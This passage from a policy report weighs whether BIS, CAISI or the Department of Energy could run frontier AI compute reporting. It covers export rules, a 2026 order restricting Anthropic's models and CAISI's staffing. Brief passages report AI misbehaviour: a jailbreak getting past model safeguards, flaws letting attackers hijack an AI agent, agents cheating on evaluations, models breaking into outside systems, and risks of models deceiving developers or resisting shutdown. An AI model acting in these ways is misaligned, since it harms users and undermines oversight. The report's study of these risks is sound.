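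Other critics argued that Biden was using an emergency supply law to regulate a technology in general. This criticism has some merit, because the proposal justified its questions by the military's need for reliable models, which is a better reason to ask how much computing power is available than to ask whether a model can copy itself. A new statute would settle the matter, because BIS would no longer have to present AI oversight as a study of defense suppliers.

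Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order the following January. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left the survey power in place. As long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, Commerce could probably send another survey without a new law. But the penalties would be weak. Willfully ignoring a survey is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, whereas most violations of the FRONTIER Act would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

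### Surveys and chemical declarations

BIS has surveyed defense-related industries since the 1980s, often at the request of the Defense Department, DHS or NASA, but AI developers were a new subject for the program. A typical survey covers a company's workforce, suppliers, finances, production and research. The law restricts what BIS may publish from the answers. In 2024, for example, BIS surveyed companies about their use of older types of chips. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said about half of the companies did not know where their chips came from.

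That result was useful, though it also shows a limit of surveys. BIS is good at compiling what companies know and are willing to report, but surveys have given it little practice at checking one company's figures against other companies' records, which it would have to do with training reports.

BIS's work under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match. The United States ratified the treaty in 1997, and BIS helps the country comply by collecting declarations from commercial chemical plants. Like a compute rule, the chemical rules set thresholds by quantity. A plant must declare its production of phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, if it produces more than 30 metric tons a year. For most of the treaty's more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold is one metric ton. Companies declare what they did in the past year and what they expect to do in the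 next.

BIS passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit a sample of plants. BIS officials prepare each plant for the visit, accompany the inspectors, and help the company protect trade secrets that the treaty does not require it to reveal. The bureau has done this for over two decades with hundreds of plants, so it has experience with confidential technical filings and unwelcome inspections.

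In the chemical program, however, international inspectors do the technical checking, and BIS acts more as host and go-between. No international body inspects AI training runs, so if BIS collected compute reports, it would have to provide the inspectors itself. It would also have to question companies rather than help them prepare for inspections, as it does in the chemical program.

### Staff, budget and expertise

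BIS had roughly 600 positions in the mid-2020s, spread across licensing, enforcement, industry studies and treaty work. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. This staff and budget are enough for a reporting program with a few dozen filers, if some employees work only on it.

The bureau's main technical strength is in chips. Its export rules rate a chip by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16-bit precision (990 × 16) and 8-bit precision (1,980 × 8). Using TPP therefore resolves the ambiguity described earlier, where the same cluster threshold could mean either 100,000 chips or 50,000. But BIS did not use TPP in its 2024 reporting proposal, which left the precision unspecified.

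BIS has also learned how quickly companies adapt to a technical definition. Its October 2022 chip rule depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed chips for China with slower links, and BIS took about a year to close the gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2024 that companies had trouble complying with the chip rules and that BIS had responded with revisions and guidance. The agency administering a compute threshold would have to make similar revisions, and should preferably make them faster than BIS did.

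The bureau's data systems are a weaker point. In 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that the bureau's enforcement analysts relied on old databases, spreadsheets and ordinary web searches. Even a poor database could handle a few dozen AI reports, but using it to find companies that should have filed and did not would be much harder.

There is much less evidence that BIS understands AI training. It has never run a program to evaluate models, and few of its engineers have likely worked on a large training run. It could define a cluster and check whether a claimed number of chips was plausible. But to judge a red-team report, it would need to get help from CAISI or another agency or hire people whom AI companies pay several times a federal salary.

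### Enforcement and licensing

BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, but they can make arrests, and the bureau can issue subpoenas and impose fines without first going to court. It uses these powers on large companies such as Seagate, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over sales of hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei.

In a more recent case, Applied Materials, a leading American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending machines through its Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, without the required licenses. The fine was twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum. The shipments were made in 2021 and 2022, so BIS took more than three years to bring a strong case against a wealthy and well-advised company. No other agency discussed here is likely to have a better record of fining technology companies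 of this size.

But the formula behind these fines would not work for compute reports, because export penalties depend on the value of a sale, and a developer that hides a training run may have sold nothing. A reporting law would need its own penalties, perhaps a daily fine that rises with the size of the cluster. It would also need quicker proceedings, because a model trained in 24 days could be four generations old by the time a case like Applied Materials' ended.

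Export licensing is a different kind of work. BIS receives around 40,000 applications in a typical year and denies only a few percent, though it returns others without a decision. In summer 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck. Companies deal with BIS partly as license applicants, which gives them a reason to answer its questions and lets BIS pressure them without proving a violation.

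The bureau has used licensing to collect information about computing power. In January 2026 it moved some AI chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register, an applicant must list remote users linked to China and several other countries, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. A compute reporting program would need similar information about who is using rented chips.

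BIS has been less careful about telling companies which rules are in force. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. Four months later, under a new president, it announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule. The bureau did not formally rescind it until November 2026, and in the meantime companies had to weigh the risks of compliance for themselves, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance explaining that one older license requirement still applied despite the pause, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients.

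Exporters can respond to this uncertainty by not shipping, but a developer unsure whether it must file a report would probably keep training and wait for the bureau to ask.

### Development that involves no export

Export control law applies when something leaves the country, moves between foreign users, or reaches a foreign national. An American developer that buys chips from an American seller and trains a model on them in Texas may export nothing. Many developers employ foreign nationals, and giving those employees the model's weights might count as an export, but a duty to report should not depend on whom a company hires.

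Congress could fix this legal problem with one sentence of legislation, and BIS already runs programs that do not depend on exports. Its industry surveys and chemical declarations apply to companies that sell only in the United States. Another BIS office handles foreign technology used inside the country, and in 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. Giving BIS domestic authority would therefore be less of a change than the bureau's reputation suggests.

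BIS's habits may be harder to change. Export officials decide whether a particular buyer should have a particular item, and they naturally look for a foreign adversary. But the danger from a domestic training run may come from the developer's own mistakes, such as losing control of a model, so BIS would need staff from outside export control. Licensing officials may also treat a report as an application and hold up a run that the law only requires the developer to disclose. Clear limits in the statute would help prevent this.

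### The 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the export rules to shut down access to AI models from Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback, according to a person quoted in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026).

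Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met with other officials the next morning. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* also names Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among those who tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was fairly simple and that other available models could produce the same results. Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Fortune (2026).

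The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to a second model, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Commerce had also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

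#### Legal authority

Commerce issued the Anthropic order through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license. BIS has often sent these letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

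Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered people of every foreign nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights, and BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

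Foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, a method known as distillation. This is a real problem that Anthropic has warned about, and the government could cite it to defend the order. But under BIS's own rules, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, so the order's legal basis looks weak. An outside company sued on June 23, three days before Commerce began to relax the restrictions.

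#### How the controls ended

Commerce let some American companies and agencies use Mythos again on June 26, after Lutnick "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on June 30, after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode lasted 18 days.

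The administration defended itself by saying it had tried persuasion first. One official called export controls "a last resort", according to Politico reporting cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If the officials were right about the danger, they needed to act within hours, and no other law let them act as quickly.

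Even so, the decision depended heavily on a few senior people. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to. The information that persuaded officials came from Amazon rather than from testing at BIS. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other laboratories.

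In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He is also a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, where he is responsible for how laboratories report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

Compute reports would include red-team results, so a developer that told BIS about a serious weakness would give it evidence for another letter. Companies might then test less thoroughly or describe their findings as vaguely as the law allowed. Giving the reports to another Commerce office would only partly help, since Lutnick signed the June letter and would oversee that office too.

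The episode can also be read as an argument for reporting. In June the government learned of a possible danger from an investor in the company, two days after the model's release, and had to decide almost overnight. With regular reports and staff who understood them, officials might have known about the weakness earlier and asked for a narrower fix. That would require a law saying when BIS may restrict a model based on a report, and who must review the decision.

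Trade policy exposes the bureau to a second kind of pressure. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they mostly own. It then suspended the rule for a year from November 10 (Federal Register, 2025). In exchange, China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Presidents are entitled to make such bargains, but if the same bureau ran a compute reporting rule, a president could trade that away too. The rule would be a less obvious bargaining chip if it applied only to domestic training.

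### The November 2026 chip rule

The bureau took on more work on November 19, 2026, when a rule on remote access to AI chips came into force. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally import. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips for a foreign data center if they know the center will give more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the 120,000-chip cluster in the earlier example.

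The rule also requires licenses for advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exports to American companies in those countries are exempt if someone files monthly reports. BIS will therefore collect regular reports on large computing sites abroad before Congress has decided whether anyone should collect such reports on domestic sites.

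Some of the definitions would be useful in a domestic scheme. For example, data centers count together if their operators link them closely enough to share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is one way to treat a training run split between two sites.

However, BIS cannot take much credit for the drafting. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Agencies often negotiate over important rules, but a bureau rarely announces that others wrote a rule in its own area of expertise. The announcement weakens the case for choosing BIS because of its experience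 in writing technical definitions.

BIS will also have to process the first license applications, set up the monthly reports and consider revisions to the rule within the same few months. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, and public comments on the rule close on January 19. This work requires engineers who understand clusters, and BIS would need the same people for domestic compute reports. If Congress assigned BIS the domestic reports in 2027 without money for separate staff, they would probably have to wait behind the license applications, which paying customers and foreign governments would be pressing BIS to decide.

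## Could the Center for AI Standards and Innovation do the job?

CAISI's main advantage over BIS is its staff, some of whom have worked for the companies that build frontier models. But it had only about 30 employees in August 2026, and no statute establishes it or lets it demand information. In 2026 the White House removed one of its directors, and anonymous officials say presidential aides now help run it.

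### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after the president signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it in NIST. While BIS surveyed developers under the order, the institute developed tests and guidance that companies could choose to use. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

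The institute continued after the order ended because the commerce secretary could keep it going under NIST's general authority to do research and develop standards. But the Trump administration left it out of an AI summit in Paris in early 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Officials soon dropped the name in that headline, and on June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. The institute had never issued a binding rule, so there were few limits to remove, and FedScoop found the center's primary role largely unchanged.

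An executive order of September 29, 2026, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The Commerce Department began changing its terminology to match, and CAISI was renamed for the second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On paper, the center is almost certainly still part of NIST, though accounts differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. But the same report mentions a "parent institute" headed by the center's acting director, who is also the director of NIST. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is still on NIST's site under the new name. One of the House bills described earlier would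 also pay for a study of moving the center out of NIST.

No statute sets out the center's duties, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a sympathetic article from mid-2026. A commerce secretary could therefore change them without asking Congress to amend the law.

### Staff and evaluations

CAISI's published evaluations are the best evidence of its technical skill. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the models' weights.

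The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) needs developers' permission to test most American frontier models, and its agreements with them have produced useful results. In 2025 its testers found two unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a web browser for the user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take over the agent's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI has also published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and this expertise would help it judge the red-team results in a developer's report.

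CAISI's record for 2026 looks thinner. The publication Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI found none, since it may have told the companies about problems privately. CAISI also seems to have tested Fable days before the Commerce Department cut off access to the model, but the results had little influence on the decision.

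The agreements would be a poor substitute for compute reports. They give CAISI access to models nearly ready for release, so it would normally see the model from the 24-day run described earlier only after training had ended. It might never see a model that the developer kept for internal use. CAISI's published work deals mainly with how models behave. Its researchers could probably tell whether a developer's account of a training run made sense, but they have little experience tracing chip sales or comparing such an account with a utility's records.

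CAISI's small staff is a more immediate problem. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August 2026 CNN report by Gold, put it at roughly 30 people. If 15 companies, the top of BIS's 2024 estimate, reported quarterly, CAISI would receive 60 reports a year. Having two specialists spend two weeks on each would take 240 person-weeks, the work of about five full-time employees. That is about a sixth of the staff, not counting any lawyers or investigators CAISI hired.

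CAISI has also been losing people. Transformer listed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as the center's head of AI safety, but by August Gold described him as its former senior technical adviser. If both descriptions were accurate when published, CAISI lost its best-known researcher that summer.

Replacing such people is hard under federal pay rules. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum pay of most government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Some also own shares in private AI companies, which makes them difficult for the government to employ.

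### The budget, and the comparison with Britain

Congress gives CAISI about $10 million a year. The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. That brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

Journalists and advocates often compare the center's funding with the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, but their estimates of how many times larger the British budget is range from six to ten. Multiplying each ratio by the American figure used to calculate it gives the British figure, which shows why the ratios differ.

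| Source | CAISI's funding | British funding as a multiple | Implied British budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, mid-2026 | About $15 million | Almost 6 | Just under $90 million |
| ABC News, November 2026 | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, with figures from mid-2025 | $10 million | About 10 | About $100 million |

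The two 2026 ratios imply similar British budgets and differ mainly because Transformer counted the loan. The Federation's memo predates the loan. It also cites the British institute's initial funding of £100 million (about $125 million), which may have raised the memo's ratio because that sum was not an annual budget. The ratio of eight seems the most useful for a new legal duty that would last for years, because CAISI cannot count on the loan after two years.

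The British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, so it is a better model for testing than for enforcement. But it informs British regulation and works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre.

The shortage of money also limits what CAISI can test. The Federation's memo cites an estimate that a government testing cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. At about $2 per chip-hour, renting 512 chips all year would cost about $9 million, nearly all of CAISI's regular appropriation. Reading compute reports would take much less computing power than testing, but the same people would do both.

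### An agency used to asking

NIST relies mostly on persuasion. It publishes standards and measurement methods, and companies adopt them because customers, insurers or other agencies expect it. CAISI works in much the same way. On its web page, it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and lists voluntary agreements and standards among its tasks. It has never fined a company, and it has no inspectors.

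NIST has some experience with compulsory powers. Since 2002 it has been able to investigate serious building failures, enter the site, collect evidence and issue subpoenas. Congress designed this power for learning rather than punishment, and litigants cannot use NIST's reports as evidence in suits for damages. The investigations can also be slow. NIST was still studying the 2021 collapse of a condominium tower in Surfside, Florida, more than four years later. A collapsed building is hard to hide, so this experience would be of limited use against a company that concealed a training run.

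NIST also helps run a program that certifies encryption products. Private laboratories test the products, government staff review the results, and federal agencies may use only certified products for sensitive data. Companies comply because they want government customers, although they have often waited a year or more for a certificate. A similar purchasing rule could push AI developers to file compute reports, but it would put no pressure on developers that do not sell to the government.

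Some people who value CAISI's testing would therefore prefer to keep it away from mandatory duties. Developers currently show its researchers unreleased models and can discuss problems with them informally. If those researchers could start a penalty case, company lawyers would want to attend the meetings, and engineers would probably answer only what they were asked. CAISI could then lose knowledge that no reporting form would capture. According to Gold, much of the industry sees CAISI as the natural place to deal with the government on testing and standards. Its lack of regulatory power is presumably part of the attraction.

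But a developer that can refuse CAISI access can also show it a model late, limit the tests, or stop cooperating when the results become awkward, and CAISI has nothing to withhold in return. The five developers known to have agreements with CAISI are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not among them, though it was one of the companies that disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems.

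The strongest evidence that a legal duty would not end cooperation is OpenAI's June 2026 proposal that CAISI carry out mandatory evaluations of frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without the evaluation. The duty would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to meet its deadlines. Developers would also help write the methods CAISI used to evaluate their models.

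So OpenAI was accepting a fairly mild duty. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter one, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests. Both companies took these positions publicly as part of a lobbying campaign, and they might resist the detailed rules. Still, a duty only to report seems unlikely to drive away two developers that have asked for mandatory testing.

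Compute reports also depend less on goodwill than testing does. A company can state the number of operations in a run, the location of the cluster and the start date on a form, and outside records can partly confirm them. CAISI's main difficulty would come when a developer first filed late or submitted a nonsensical report. Someone would then have to send a formal demand, which nobody at the center has done before.

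### Who ran the center in 2026

Three people led CAISI in 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, whom the White House removed in April after four days. Transformer reported that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, but officials have not confirmed the reason.

Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned after about three months. His departure, confirmed on July 20, left the center without a permanent leader (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was also new to the government. NIST had announced his confirmation only two weeks earlier (NIST, 2026), and before that he was dean of engineering at Purdue University. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California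 Democrat, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had no permanent director, and the center still had none in November.

The May 5 notice about testing agreements was on NIST's public website, so its disappearance is also a matter of record. The explanation comes from anonymous sources, who told Gold that the White House wanted the notice deleted because it would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. They also said the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. No official has confirmed this on the record, though the center's silence afterwards is consistent with it.

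The center also stopped publishing reports on models. Transformer dated the halt to June and attributed it to the administration. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. But the center's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. Either the halt came late in the month, or officials made an exception for at least one Chinese model.

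The claims about White House control all come from unnamed people, though more than one outlet has reported them. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that a White House official had described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

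Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. The two accounts differ on whether anyone has physically or formally moved, but in both, senior staff answer to presidential aides, which is probably true.

If it is, a law naming CAISI's director as the recipient of compute reports might not determine who reads them. The director could be a temporary appointee, and the senior staff who interpret the reports could work for Kratsios and Cairncross. Cairncross's office has also proposed a large AI evaluation center under the director of national intelligence, according to The Next Web, so he may not want CAISI to remain the government's main testing body.

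#### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up under Jay Clayton in October, adds another layer of White House coordination. According to Fortune, the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

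The task force has no known testing staff, so it does not replace CAISI. But it gives AI companies another route to the president, and one of its vice chairs already handles how laboratories report incidents. A developer that disliked a question from CAISI could complain to people with far more power than CAISI's acting director.

#### The case for being close to the president

Some people think the new arrangement will help the center. They told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official quoted by The Information explained the arrangement by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had kept CAISI's leaders too far from the decisions on AI.

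The Fable episode gives this argument some support. CAISI was then working inside NIST, at a distance from the White House, and senior officials made the decision largely without it. That distance had not protected the center from the White House, which had removed Burns two months earlier. Britain's institute, by contrast, has close ties to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer described the institute as more influential than its American counterpart.

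So far the benefits are hard to see. In November CAISI still had $10 million in funding and no permanent director, and it was still not publishing its research. Influence with the president is also more useful to an adviser than to the office that collects compute reports. That office must apply the same rules to every company, and it will sometimes have to pursue one whose chief executive has influence with the president.

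### Plans to enlarge it

The most modest plan is to write CAISI into law largely unchanged. The House Science Committee's bill would do this, and Transformer reported that it would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that this would let the center do roughly its current work "but maybe a little bit better". The $20 million is about a quarter of the British institute's budget.

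A statute establishing the center would make it harder to close or rename, and a more secure job might attract better applicants. The statute would not by itself have kept Burns in the job, because a law that creates an office does not usually stop the president or a cabinet secretary from dismissing its head. CAISI could demand a compute report only if Congress also gave it that power.

Other proposals would take the center out of NIST. It could become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, which would remove a layer between its director and the secretary and might make it easier to build an enforcement staff. But it would lose some of the trust companies have in NIST as a neutral scientific body. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had considered moving it to the departments of Energy, Defense or State. Gold's sources mentioned the White House, which would be the worst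 place to send compulsory reports because the companies filing them lobby the president.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo on a national center proposes a much larger "CAISI+" that would remain in the Commerce Department. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, and would have 80 to 150 technical staff. The British institute's budget falls near the bottom of that annual range. CAISI+ would test models on a highly secure cluster with no connection to outside networks, and its director could send warnings directly to the president and the National Security Council.

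This ambitious plan would solve the problems of staff and computing power, but it is cautious about legal powers. It would have the White House study whether CAISI+ needs subpoenas, an incident reporting system or authority over compute, and then tell Congress what is missing. A reporting law would have to supply those powers from the start. The plan called for CAISI+ to be at full capacity by early 2027, but nothing close to it existed in December 2026.

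The Federation's other plan addresses pay by having the Commerce Department sponsor a National AI Laboratory, which could offer higher salaries than the civil service. The government would fund this research center and an outside organization would run it, as the California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A small version would employ dozens of researchers and support staff for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation's example of a larger one is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. CAISI would oversee the laboratory and remain responsible for standards and policy.

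That arrangement could suit compute reports fairly well. The laboratory's engineers could check whether a developer's figures were plausible. Federal employees at CAISI would write the rules and decide when to take action against a company, since those tasks belong to government officials. The laboratory would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because many of its researchers would come from the companies that file the reports, and some would later return to them. Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months to establish, so one that Commerce announced in early 2027 would probably not open before the second half of 2028.

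## Could the Department of Energy do the job?

DOE already has laboratories of the kind that the Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor for CAISI. Contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories and can pay more than the civil service does. The laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a congressional bill. Most of them do not work on AI, but even 1% would be about 400 people, more than ten times CAISI's staff.

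Three parts of DOE also have something that a compute reporting regime needs, though none has ever regulated AI companies. The Office of Science funds basic research and oversees most of the laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, manages the nuclear weapons stockpile and oversees the three laboratories that design and maintain the weapons. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects energy statistics.

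### What the laboratories know about large computers

DOE has been buying some of the world's fastest computers for decades. Engineers at its laboratories write the specifications, test each machine before the government accepts it, and keep it running. They would quickly notice if a developer's figures for chips, power and speed were inconsistent.

But DOE's machines are much smaller than the clusters companies would report. Lux, a new AI supercomputer in Tennessee, has more than 4,000 AMD chips and a peak of 2 × 10^19 operations per second for training with 8-bit numbers, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its 16-bit peak is about half that, or a tenth of the cluster threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal. Running at 40% of its 8-bit peak, Lux would need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. In November 2026 it ranked 14th on the Top500 list of supercomputers, which ranks machines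 by their speed at high-precision scientific computing and leaves out most corporate AI clusters.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes a much larger planned machine, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Each chip can perform roughly 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so the system would have a peak of 2.25 × 10^20, more than twice the threshold. It could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 13 days. But the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood noted that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would be located. If companies own and operate most of it, DOE will learn less from it than the announcement implies.

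Even DOE's figures can be hard to compare. In October 2025 Oak Ridge's director said Lux would have three times the AI performance of El Capitan, the weapons program's largest computer, which had scored 16.7 × 10^18 operations per second on an AI benchmark (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That would put Lux at about 50 × 10^18. Oak Ridge now lists Lux at 40 × 10^18 at 4-bit precision and 20 × 10^18 at 8-bit. Laboratory engineers are well qualified to write definitions that make such figures comparable.

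The laboratories have less experience of training frontier models. In 2023 Oak Ridge researchers measured how efficiently the lab's Frontier supercomputer could train a model with a trillion weights, and reached about 32% of peak speed using 3,072 chips. An auditor needs measurements like this to judge whether the developer in the earlier example, who claimed only 20%, was hiding something. But this was only a speed test, and no laboratory is known to have completed a run near 10^26 operations. AI companies know far more about recent practice, such as how much computing they use for later rounds of training. DOE's current staff could probably check a cluster report, but the department would need to hire people from AI companies to check some training-run reports.

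### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

DOE can also test whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon. Developers cannot legally do this by themselves because it requires comparing the model's answers with classified information. NNSA has people who can do this, and in April 2024 it began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret environment. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic published the detailed results.

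NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically, and reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. This let NNSA share its knowledge without revealing weapons secrets, and Anthropic did not have to give the government its customers' conversations.

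In November 2024, DOE and ten of its laboratories also joined a group of agencies, led by CAISI's predecessor, that tested models for national security risks.

This experience would help DOE interpret the red-team results in a developer's report. If a developer wrote that its model "did not provide meaningful nuclear assistance", NNSA could check the claim without sending the report to another department. The laboratories also do substantial work on biology and cybersecurity, but they have no special knowledge of whether a model might deceive its developers or resist being shut down. CAISI's staff understand those risks better. The nuclear tests were also voluntary, so they don't show that DOE could get a model from a company that refused.

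### Could electricity data reveal an unreported cluster?

Within DOE, EIA has the most experience requiring companies to report data. In 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress gave the government broad power to demand energy information. In 1976 it set up the office that became EIA, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026), a paper in favor of data center reporting. EIA now runs ten surveys of the electricity industry alone, including a daily one, according to a Federal Register notice. Its administrator can collect and publish data without the Secretary of Energy's approval. Companies that refuse to answer risk fines of thousands of dollars a day, which are too small to matter to a frontier developer.

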